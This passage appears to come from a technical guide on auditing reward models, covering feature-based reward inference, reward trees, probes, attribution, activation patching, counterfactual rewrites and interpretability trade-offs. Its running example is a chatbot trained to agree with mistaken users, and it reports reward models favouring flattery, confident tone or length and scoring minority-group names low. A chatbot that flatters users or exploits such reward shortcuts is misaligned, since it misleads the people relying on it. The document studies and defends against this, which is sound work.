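Bou and colleagues tested whether the distribution could reveal shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts and trying to detect the resulting texts. The toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance, with an AUC of at most 0.58. The average inferred reward reached an AUC of about 0.70, and the variance of the inferred reward reached 0.88.

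They also found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and how far a text lay from the training data. Much of that follows from the formula. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is

σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + … + σₙ²φₙ²,

where σᵢ is the uncertainty in weight i and φᵢ is measured from the training average. The sum grows as a text moves away from that average in any direction. It is a useful alarm for unfamiliar text, but the test doesn't establish that it can find a shortcut the model learned in training, since the researchers planted the keywords themselves.

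The best evidence of a real shortcut came from using the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. An auditor can repeat this test if she has the original model and enough computing power.

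Bou and colleagues don't audit a model whose objective is unknown, and they acknowledge that using a classifier as the ground truth may limit how well their results generalize. On their second task, helpfulness, accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both models they tried. They also don't name any features, so their output is a distribution over thousands of weights that people can't interpret. Comparing a trained model with its original version reveals everything that training changed, so if training also made the responses longer, length may get a weight even if nobody rewarded it.

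An auditor could keep the distribution but replace the features with a dozen named ones. With so few features, she could track how the weights vary together instead of assuming they are independent. She might then report that the weight for "agrees with a mistaken user" is between −0.2 and 1.1, and that the data can't separate it from "sounds warm". A compliance reader could respond by asking for more tests.

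### Noticing and teaching a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues built a robot arm that can detect when its list of features is too short. They add a number β to the usual model of human choices:

P(route) ∝ exp(β · reward).

β measures how closely people's choices fit the reward, and a value near zero means that they barely fit it. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot estimates β by comparing the push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot's only feature is height, and someone shoves the arm sideways, away from a laptop, which also lowers the arm slightly. A much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so the estimate of β is low. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature.

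The person teaches the robot a feature with feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, she places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems comfortable. The feature's value should fall at every step, so a trace of 31 positions provides 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the same loss that trains a reward model on preferences. The robot learns how much weight to give the feature only after this step.

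Learning a feature separately from its weight helps audits because someone can check the feature before it affects anything. Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated arm three features, and the results were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. However, a feature taught by example can still measure the wrong thing. Spurious correlations made training on positions and angles together difficult even for the expert, so the reported results use one or the other.

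For a chatbot, the policy's owner could write five versions of a response, from fully endorsing a user's mistake to plainly correcting it. That gives ten ordered pairs, and a few dozen such sets might be enough to train a first version of the feature.

β can be low because the agent is erratic, even when no feature is missing. It can also stay high when a feature is missing, as it did for the auditor who left out the laptop and kept the person.

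### Proposing features in words

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), has a language model suggest the missing feature. Their method, ALGAE, gives GPT-4o a description of the task, a human demonstration and the best route under the current reward, and asks for one feature that explains how the demonstration is better. GPT-4o then writes code to compute that feature, and IRL refits the weights. If the new best route still differs too much from the demonstration, ALGAE repeats the cycle.

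The contrast keeps the list short, whereas GPT-4o tended to include irrelevant features when Peng and colleagues asked it to propose them all at once. In tests where a simulated arm had to avoid a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90 with new goal locations and the best alternative scored 0.63, on a scale where 1 was the best possible route and 0 the worst. But when the arm had to keep away from a person, ALGAE scored 0.66 and one of the alternatives scored 0.67.

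The resulting features are unusually easy to audit. "Distance from the hand to the laptop" is a readable name, and anyone can rerun the code that computes it. Features of text would be harder to define this way, since no short program can measure whether a response endorses a false belief.

ALGAE has two limitations that matter more in an audit than in robotics. In the simulated experiments, the stopping test compared routes using the true features, which an auditor doesn't have. And Peng and colleagues say the method works only when the language model's expectations agree with the desired behaviour. GPT-4o may well suggest that a robot carrying coffee is avoiding a laptop, because that is sensible. An auditor is often looking for a reward that isn't sensible, such as one for confident tone, and a language model that tends to produce plausible explanations may miss it. The auditor should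 therefore ask for several candidate features and test each one on behaviour the language model wasn't shown.

### Reward trees

A reward tree, like a weighted sum, is a readable form. It is a branching series of yes-or-no questions with a score at the end of each path. For example, the first question might be whether the user is mistaken, and the second whether the response agrees with the user.

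| Is the user mistaken? | Does the response agree? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | 0 |

A compliance reader can quickly see that endorsing a mistake earns two more points than correcting it. A tree represents this by combining features along its branches, whereas a weighted sum would need a special combined feature.

The advantage shrinks quickly as the tree gets deeper. A tree with three levels of questions has up to eight endings, and one with ten levels has up to 1,024. A reader needs only ten answers to follow one decision in the deeper tree, but has to look at every ending to check the whole reward against a policy. Trees are also clumsy for simple sums. A weighted sum of ten yes-or-no features can be written as a list of ten weights, but a tree may need all 1,024 endings to reproduce it exactly.

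Readability also depends on what each question refers to. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, a 2024 Reinforcement Learning Conference paper, presents a method that learns trees from preferences, including preferences about images, without hand-chosen features. A question in such a tree may depend on a whole image, so the paper explains it by combining many individual examples. The auditor then has to name what the question detects, as with a sparse autoencoder's features. A question such as "Is the hand within 30 centimetres of the laptop?" needs no such explanation, but a person has to devise it beforehand.

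The project's summary reports that these trees often train agents about as well as larger neural networks do, and that reading a tree exposed cases of misalignment without anyone having to train an agent on the reward. An auditor should still try a shallow tree with named questions first, and add depth only where it changes which behaviour gets the highest reward.

### Signs that the basis is too poor

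Suppose a chatbot chooses between two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that doesn't, and exactly one of them is accurate. It always picks the answer that agrees. The auditor's list of features includes accuracy but not agreement, and 90% of the users in her data are right.

The chatbot picks the accurate answer 90% of the time, so accuracy seems to explain most of its choices. Collecting more data of the same kind won't explain the other 10%. To find out whether those choices are just noise, the auditor can compare the predictions from her list of features with those of a model that isn't limited to the list, as the recovered-signal measure does. If that model predicts nearly all the choices, her list is missing something. If it also predicts only 90%, the chatbot may be choosing at random in the other cases, or the model may not be good enough to predict them.

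She should also fit the weights separately in different settings. The Bradley–Terry formula gives accuracy a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in her data, but ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, among users who are right only 20% of the time. A chatbot that valued accuracy for its own sake wouldn't show this reversal. Weights can also shift because the true reward changes with the prompt, as it does in ArmoRM, but a single table of weights would mislead the reader then too.

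Confidence on unfamiliar prompts is the hardest of these signs to notice. With 10,000 comparisons from the first setting, the auditor would predict that the chatbot gives the accurate answer between 89% and 91% of the time. Her prediction would stay the same on prompts where every user is mistaken, although the chatbot never gives the accurate answer there. More data from the first setting would only narrow the range. An alarm based on the variance of the reward wouldn't go off, because the new pairs look like the old ones when accuracy is the only feature. She should therefore judge how unfamiliar a prompt is from a richer description, such as a language model's full internal state, and compare her predictions with the chatbot's answers on the prompts that stand out.

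## Testing whether the reward model uses the features it is described by

Suppose an audit report lists "accurate: +2". A compliance reader will take this to mean that the reward model gives a response more points for being accurate. The auditor may have evidence only for something weaker, because there are three different claims she could be making:

- The feature is present in the activations, which are the numbers that the model's layers compute while processing a response. Someone who sees them can tell whether the response is accurate.
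- The feature correlates with the score. Accurate responses get higher scores on average.
- The feature affects the score. Making a response accurate, and changing nothing else, raises its score.

A reward model may detect a feature, such as a response being in French, without using it to compute the score. A feature can also correlate with the score without affecting it, as accuracy does when the model scores only length and accurate answers tend to be longer. A feature can also affect the score without correlating with it. If politeness adds two points, but polite responses tend to be shorter and lose two points on average for that, polite and rude responses will have the same average score.

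### Linear probes

The auditor trains a linear probe to test whether a feature is present. She takes several hundred responses that people have labelled as, say, confident in tone or not, runs each one through the reward model and records the internal state φ. She then fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from φ and checks its accuracy on new responses. The regression's weights v are a direction in the same space as the reward model's weights w.

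An accurate probe doesn't tell her much on its own. Reward models start out as language models, which need to represent tone to predict text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies have found many kinds of information in activations, but that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence. A sensible control is to train the same probe on the language model from before reward training. If it does equally well there, reward training may not have contributed to the probe's accuracy.

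The control matters even when the probe is meant to detect the reward itself. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) rewarded small language models for writing positive film reviews. They then took sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far the activations for "great" and "awful" lay from those for "okay". They trained the probe to predict these distances, using their own labels to make the distances positive for positive words and negative for negative ones. Any competent language model has different activations for "great" and "awful", so a probe could learn to tell them apart in a model that nobody had rewarded.

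### From a direction to an effect

Moving φ along v doesn't change wᵀφ if v is at right angles to w, so the auditor can next check the angle between v and w. Nadaf did this for six concepts, representing each concept's direction by the average difference in φ between examples with and without the concept. He then added increasing amounts of each direction to the internal state and recorded the score. The table gives his results for four of the concepts in Skywork's reward model. The last column gives the average change in score divided by its standard deviation, from a separate test with pairs of texts.

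| Concept | Cosine with w | Points per unit added | Effect of changing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.00 | −5.82 for flattering agreement (2 pairs) |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.91 | −1.13 for length (3 pairs) |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.77 | −2.08 for a confident tone (2 pairs) |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.71 | Not tested |

The score rose in a straight line as Nadaf added more of each direction. He takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a direction, but his method almost guarantees a straight line. By default, his software adds the direction v at the last layer, where the score is roughly wᵀφ. Adding α units of v there must raise the score by about α · wᵀv, whatever v represents. For all six concepts, the points per unit are between 2.8 and 3 times the cosine between v and w, as this formula predicts. The intervention therefore adds very little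 information beyond the angle between the two vectors.

The feature names are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging are near-opposites, yet both directions point towards a higher reward. In all three cases with a matching text test, that test gives the opposite result. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That could be right, but it wouldn't explain the results for confidence or length. The directions may instead reflect something the example texts had in common, such as being better written. The text tests are far too small to settle this, and Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs for each feature.

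For ArmoRM, none of the six cosines exceeded 0.08 in absolute value. Nadaf again used the average of the model's weights, so a concept could matter a lot on some prompts but barely affect these cosines.

He also compared directions for four kinds of preference: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork's model, the cosines between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, and in ArmoRM from 0.34 to 0.95. None of them conflict, but they overlap so much that a probe for safety would partly pick up helpfulness. (This comparison doesn't cover ArmoRM's 19 sets of weights themselves, although the software can run it on them.)

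### Attribution along the weight vector

Attribution divides the score among the parts of the network. Each of the 32 layers in these models has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's state separately. Every block adds its output to a running total, and φ is what the total has become at the end:

φ = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂,

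where e is the initial representation of the last token, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer l. Multiplying both sides by w splits the score into 65 contributions, such as wᵀm₃₂ for the last feed-forward block. To explain a preference, the auditor calculates the contributions for both responses and subtracts. (The formula ignores a normalisation step just before the score.)

By this measure, the reward seems to come mostly from the end of the network. Nadaf ran the attribution on 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each category.

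Most audit reports give a named feature's contribution as its value times its weight. This accounts exactly for how the score adds up, but it doesn't show what the score would have been without the feature.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures that directly for a block of the network:

1. Run the preferred and the rejected response through the reward model and save every block's output.
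2. Run the preferred response again, but replace one block's output with the saved output from the rejected response.
3. Let the rest of the network continue as usual and record how far the score falls.
4. Repeat for every other block.

A large fall means the preferred response's score depends on that block's normal output. The auditor can also patch in the other direction to find which blocks are enough to raise the rejected response's score.

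Nadaf compared the two methods by ranking all 64 blocks by the size of their contribution and again by the size of their patching effect. If attribution were a good guide to causes, the two rankings would have a correlation close to 1. The average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork's model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For each model, Nadaf used only three of the roughly 695 preference pairs available, one each for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Patching every block takes about 30 minutes for one pair, while attribution takes ten seconds. The six correlations range from −0.445 to +0.125.

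On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the most, 5.60 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31 points, although its contribution was unremarkable.

### Why the two methods disagree

Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. Suppose an early block D detects that a response is polite. If D has detected politeness, a middle block A adds five points, and a late block B adds them if A hasn't.

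| Block | Contribution to the score | Fall in score when patched |
|---|---|---|
| D, detects politeness | 0 | 5 |
| A, adds the points | 5 | 0 |
| B, adds them if A hasn't | 0 | 0 |

Attribution credits A with all five points, but patching A doesn't change the score because B replaces them. Patching D removes all five, although D adds nothing to the score directly.

The two measures can differ even without a backup if the network is nonlinear. Let φ = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), and suppose the network divides φ by its length before computing the score. The length is 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The block that supplied the 4 contributes nothing to the score, because w is 0 in that entry. But if the auditor removes the 4, the length falls to 3 and the score rises to 1.

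Redundancy doesn't easily explain the near-zero effect of the last feed-forward block, however, because no later block can compensate for it. Only the normalisation and the final weights come after it. The cause may be how the software handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position and seems to stop at the end of the shorter text. The model computes the score at the last token, so if the preferred response is longer, the patch never reaches that token and the last block's effect must be zero.

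Patching early blocks has a different problem, because the copied activations belong to different words and later layers receive a mixture of two texts. The change of 30 points is almost five times the average gap between two helpfulness responses (6.4 points), so the patched network was probably computing something it would never compute for real text. Nadaf warns about this risk and includes a tool that flags unusual activations.

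So the negative correlation isn't reliable evidence that attributions are backwards. But the worked examples show that basing a report on attributions alone is risky. A reader who sees "politeness: 5 points" will assume that a rude version of the response would lose five points, even though nobody has tested that.

### Changing a feature inside the model

The auditor can also intervene on a single sparse autoencoder feature rather than a whole block. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested one feature that GPT-4o had linked to refusing harmful requests and discouraging violence. They multiplied its value by five while the reward model scored 20 pairs of responses about safety and 20 pairs from ordinary chat. The preferred responses' scores rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs.

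The rise of 1.04 is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the feature inside the network, three-quarters of the way through its layers, and the score moved in the expected direction. The 0.02 is less informative, because a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most texts, and multiplying zero by five changes nothing. Shi and colleagues treat the contrast as evidence that the feature is specific to safety, but any feature that is rarely active in chat would give the same result. Adding a fixed amount to the feature in both sets of pairs would be a better test. The auditor should also make equally large changes to some unrelated features, to check that they don't raise the score as much.

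In a model like SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features, editing a feature's value or weight changes the score by a known amount. This confirms how the score is computed, but not that the feature's name is accurate.

### Rewriting the response twice

A compliance reader cares about what happens when the text changes, so the most direct test is to change the text, but it is difficult to change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this difficulty in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite every review to change whether it began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the typos but not on the first letter. GPT-4o was supposed to change nothing else, but it also fixed the typos.

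| Version of one review | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel costs two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o has corrected both. RATE averages this second comparison over many responses:

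effect = average of [score of the rewrite with the feature − score of the rewrite without it].

As Reber and colleagues increased the share of words with typos, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple difference in average scores both moved further from zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly a measurement artefact. They also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity. An auditor who finds a large weight on length should therefore check it with RATE before reporting a fault.

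The method relies on two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Fixing typos meets this condition. But if the language model adds examples when it makes a response more helpful and deletes them when it makes one less helpful, the difference in length won't cancel. The auditor can check for this by comparing the length, formatting and spelling of the two rewrites. Second, the effects on the reward must be additive, so that a typo lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the response has the feature.

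Single edits may also have made RewardExplainer's explanations look worse than they are. If the language model that removed each behaviour from the winning response also tidied up the text, the reward could have risen even if the reward model favoured that behaviour.

Reber and colleagues also estimate a feature's effect on reward separately for responses that already have the feature and responses that lack it, because the two effects can differ substantially. To predict whether training will make a chatbot flatter its users, an auditor mostly needs the effect for responses that lack flattery, since most of the chatbot's responses probably don't contain any yet.

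When a user is mistaken, rewriting a correction to agree with them also makes it wrong, even if the rewrite changes nothing else. The auditor can separate the effects of agreement and accuracy with a third version that contradicts the user but makes a different mistake. If the agreeing answer scores higher than this version, the model rewards agreement. If the two score the same and the correction scores higher, the model is probably responding to accuracy.

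The test is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice. It also needs only the reward model's scores, so an outside auditor can run it without access to the model's internals. But it works only for features that a language model can add and remove, and somebody has to read a sample of the rewrites to check whether the feature was actually added or removed.

### Changing the training data

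An auditor who has the training data can ask whether a set of features picks out the examples that taught the model a behaviour. Shi and colleagues did this for safety. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 preference pairs, trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations, and scored each feature by how much more active it was on preferred responses than on rejected ones:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C).

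Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are feature i's total activation on the preferred and the rejected responses, and C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They used these features to find the pairs in which the preferred response was most clearly the safer one, swapped the labels on those pairs, and trained a new reward model. The table shows RewardBench results for the 1-billion-parameter model after swapping 5% of the labels.

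| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By the 32 safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

The pairs selected using the features affected safety and hardly anything else. Swapping the labels on just 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs directly, without features, swapping 5% left safety accuracy at 91.9%.

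This is good evidence that the features track what a reward model can learn about safety from the data, but weaker evidence that the finished reward model computes its scores from them. Swapping a label reverses the training signal for every difference between the two responses, and the new model could have learned from any of those differences.

At least one of the descriptions could also mislead a compliance reader. Feature 11702 is more active on rejected responses, so Shi and colleagues list it among the features linked to unsafe behaviour. But both GPT-4o and the human annotators described the feature as avoiding violence and harm, so a reader would conclude that the reward model penalises caution. It may do so if the annotators who chose between responses disliked needless refusals. In one of the published examples, the rejected response declines to give tips for a video game.

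Shi and colleagues also removed the pairs that scored lowest on the safety features. Removing 4% modestly raised safety accuracy, from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. An auditor may learn more from reading those pairs. In one, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught, and the label favours the response that helps over the one that advises against it. A compliance reader can see what is wrong with that label without knowing anything about features.

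### Preferences nobody thought to name

All of these tests start from a feature that somebody has already identified. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, started from the vocabulary instead. They had ten open reward models, including ArmoRM and the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 answers for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They then read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

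Two models from the same developer scored different words as best. One ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, and the other ranked "freedom" first. More worryingly, the second model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, among fragments of computer code, and the first ranked "blacks" near the bottom, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups appear too often in the rejected examples in the training data, so the models learn to give the names themselves low scores.

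They also found that most of the models gave common words higher scores. After they controlled for how positive a word is, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". No policy would list "uses common words" as a feature, so an audit based only on named features probably wouldn't test for it.

One-word answers are very different from the responses reward models normally score, and the name of a group of people is an odd answer to this question. A low score for "homosexuals" therefore doesn't establish that the model marks down a helpful paragraph about gay people. Christian and colleagues did, though, find similar biases using longer sequences of tokens that they generated with an automated search. An auditor can follow up by comparing the scores of ordinary responses that differ only in which group they mention. If the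 gap persists, she should add the feature to the report even though nobody asked for it.

### The order of the tests

The auditor should start with the token search, because it can add features to the list before she starts testing them. She should then run the tests that take little effort and can expose a bad feature early.

| Test | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Token search | Scores | An extreme word or name that no listed feature explains |
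| Linear probe | Activations and labelled responses | Accuracy near chance, or no better than on the original language model |
| Correlation with the score, within each prompt | Scores | A weight that vanishes or changes sign between groups of prompts |
| Attribution | Activations and weights | Large contributions from features without a clear name |
| Double rewrite | Scores and a language model | No effect, or one with the opposite sign to the reported weight |
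| Changing the feature inside the model | Activations | Unrelated features move the score just as much |
| Swapping labels and retraining | Training data and computing power | Accuracy falls on everything, or on nothing |

A feature belongs in the report if rewriting the text to change that feature changes the score as the report predicts, and the rewrites differ in nothing else that affects the score. This holds even if a linear probe failed to find the feature or the feature correlated only weakly with the score. The model may represent the feature in a way that a linear probe can't detect, and another feature may be cancelling the correlation.

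A feature that passes the first tests but fails the double rewrite still predicts the score, probably because it correlates with another property that the model uses. The auditor can look for candidates by checking which other properties, such as length or formatting, vary with the feature across the original responses, and then run the double rewrite on each one. Until one passes, the auditor can report, if the feature is accuracy for example, that accurate responses tend to score higher, but not that the model rewards accuracy.

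## Combining a short report with a rich basis

A short list of named features leaves much of the reward model's score unexplained, and a list long enough to explain it is too long for a compliance reader. The auditor can combine the two by describing the reward model in a rich basis, adding up the basis features under a few headings from the policy, and showing the reader the totals and whatever the totals leave out. This takes more work than a short list, so the auditor should first check whether a readable description has to be less accurate.

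### Must readability cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past arrests. She points out that a chart of the trade-off from the US defence research agency DARPA has no units on its axes and was not based on data. One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well on data from one Florida county.

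She explains that a finite dataset usually allows many models that predict about equally well, a group she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

Other researchers treat the loss of accuracy as real and try to measure it. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) define a family of interpretability measures to calculate how much predictive accuracy is lost under each one. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a comparison on nearly 100 benchmark datasets. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. This supports Rudin's claim that the trade-off is often absent, but the trade-off was present in about 30% of the datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a study of 16 biopharmaceutical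 tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, though interpretable models lost only a limited amount of accuracy.

Requiring a model to be interpretable may or may not reduce accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite and Ben-David, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on which models a learner may choose. The restriction reduces accuracy only if it excludes every model that is about as accurate as the best one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives the same condition, that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

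Whether an interpretable model can match an opaque one in accuracy depends partly on the task. Rudin's strongest evidence that it can comes from tables of data, while reward models score text. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built on automatically discovered concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, which suggests that the concepts lack some of the relevant information. Rudin's counterexample is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, and it is about as accurate as the network it came from. For preferences about text, results vary even within one method. The 32 features that Movva and colleagues discovered came close to the reward model on one dataset but missed most of the signal on another.

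The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability also depends on who has to interpret the model, and it can be steep for a compliance officer even when a specialist faces none. Rudin counts a model as interpretable if its form is constrained so that it is useful to someone, who could be a specialist. SARM, the reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside, is accurate and a specialist can inspect it, but it has far too many active features for a compliance officer to read.

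Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this on people who work in the relevant field. In one study, 168 people from education looked at models that predict which students will fail. In the other, 168 people from real estate looked at models that predict which houses are expensive. Each person saw one interpretable model and one black box, and tried to predict an output of each and name its most important feature. On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. When shown a decision tree, they often picked the feature at the top as the most important, whether or not it was.

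The people who saw a black box without individual explanations had only an overview and a list of each feature's overall importance. They still did well, which is encouraging for a short report on top of a complicated model. But the tasks were to predict ordinary cases and name an important feature, and didn't test whether people could notice a fault.

Bell and colleagues also found that the size of the accuracy gap depends on the measure. For houses, overall accuracy was 0.89 for the best black box and 0.88 for the best interpretable model. Among the 25% of houses that each model ranked highest, the share that were expensive was 0.85 for the best black box and 0.78 for the best interpretable model. An auditor should therefore compare feature bases on the pairs that matter for the policy as well as on average.

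### Only one function to describe

Rudin's argument from many good models applies to a developer choosing a new reward model. It doesn't apply to an auditor, who has to describe one finished model whether or not a short list of features can reproduce it. Simple models can also beat complex ones when data are scarce, because they pick up less noise, but the auditor doesn't get this benefit because she can score as many responses as she likes.

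Rudin objects to explaining black boxes after they are trained. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and people who can't tell which ones have no reason to trust any of them. An auditor with access to the scores can answer this objection by calculating and reporting how far the description is from the real score for every pair she checks.

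The same answer doesn't work for Rudin's other objection, that an explanation can match a model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered and accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The gap between description and score would then be small, so only a causal test could expose the error.

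### The procedure

1. Before fitting anything, write down the pass marks for the reader acceptance test, the largest unexplained share to tolerate and the source of the test pairs. The policy's owner supplies the headings and the sign she expects for each.
2. Fit a weighted sum of many features to the reward model's scores, and measure the fit on new pairs.
3. Place each feature under exactly one heading. Put features that fit no heading on a separate line called "unexplained", together with the part of the score that the whole basis misses.
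4. Run the causal tests on each heading and the acceptance test on readers.
5. Send every pair that exceeds the limit to a specialist.
6. Repeat on responses from the trained chatbot, with the weights and headings unchanged.

For responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the contribution of heading G is

C_G = Σ vⱼ (fⱼ(x, y₁) − fⱼ(x, y₂)), summed over the features j under G.

If U is the unexplained line, the contributions add up exactly:

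r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_m + U.

A compliance reader can check this addition by hand. It works because no feature appears under two headings and U is defined as whatever is left.

The auditor should set the limit on acceptable loss early, because almost any limit looks reasonable to someone who has just missed a stricter one. Readers' preferences shouldn't determine it either. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) asked people to choose between a readable rule and a more accurate black box, and at least 30% preferred the rule across a wide range of accuracy losses. Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, report that explanations matter more to people when a task is uncertain. Those preferences concern tools that people would use themselves. A compliance reader can't weigh the loss from a feature she has never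 heard of, so the person responsible for the risk should set the limit.

A limit on the average fit isn't enough, so the auditor also needs limits on individual pairs and a check after training. In the earlier calculation, an omitted feature that accounted for 4% of the variance shifted by a full standard deviation during training. Keeping the shift to a quarter of a standard deviation would require omitting no more than 0.25% of the variance, which a short list is unlikely to achieve.

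Compliance staff should write the headings. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers had to explain a model to its end users, and most supplied technical information about training and evaluation. To explain individual predictions, 98% of the solutions marked the parts of the image that mattered, often without explaining how to read the markings.

### Groups that researchers have tried

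Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, built a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. They divided 23 facts about a person's credit history among ten named subscales, with one to four facts in each. "Trade Open Time", for example, combines three measures of how long someone has had credit. Each subscale produces its own risk estimate, and the model combines the ten. A user can start with these estimates and click on any of them to see how it was calculated.

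The grouped model was right 73.8% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a version without groups and 73.2% for the best black-box model. These differences are well within the variation between test runs, so grouping did not measurably reduce accuracy here. Experts at the credit-scoring company FICO gave the system an award, but Chen and colleagues don't report a test of whether it improved anyone's predictions.

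An auditor would need to change two things. First, each subscale passes through an S-shaped curve before it enters the total, so raising its internal score from 2 to 4 raises its risk estimate only from 88% to 98%. Points inside a subscale therefore don't add up to its contribution, and a plain sum is easier to check. Second, the system's short explanations rank the subscales and keep only the top two, as *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) describes. In one example, the explanation listed delinquency, which contributed 1.973, and Trade Open Time, which contributed 1.947, but omitted the other eight subscales. The original contest entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), warned that explanations which differ from the full model will sometimes be wrong.

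Grouping features doesn't suit every reader. When Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians on predicting complications after heart surgery, some of the aggregated features were harder to interpret than the original signals. Security analysts likewise found the relevant log entries more useful than features that summarised them. Each heading in an audit should therefore link to the passages in the responses that produced its total.

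### Hybrids of named signals and learned text features

Some reward models already mix readable and unreadable parts. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four named signals to a network that reads the text: length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and similarity to the prompt. In simplified notation, their reward is

r = wᵀh + vᵀf + hᵀUf,

where h is the network's internal state, f holds the four signals, and U is a table of weights for combinations of the two. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the signals raised the best model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.84 and its accuracy on pairs from 72% to 83%.

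| Signals added to the text | AUC | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.79 | 77% |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| All four | 0.84 | 83% |

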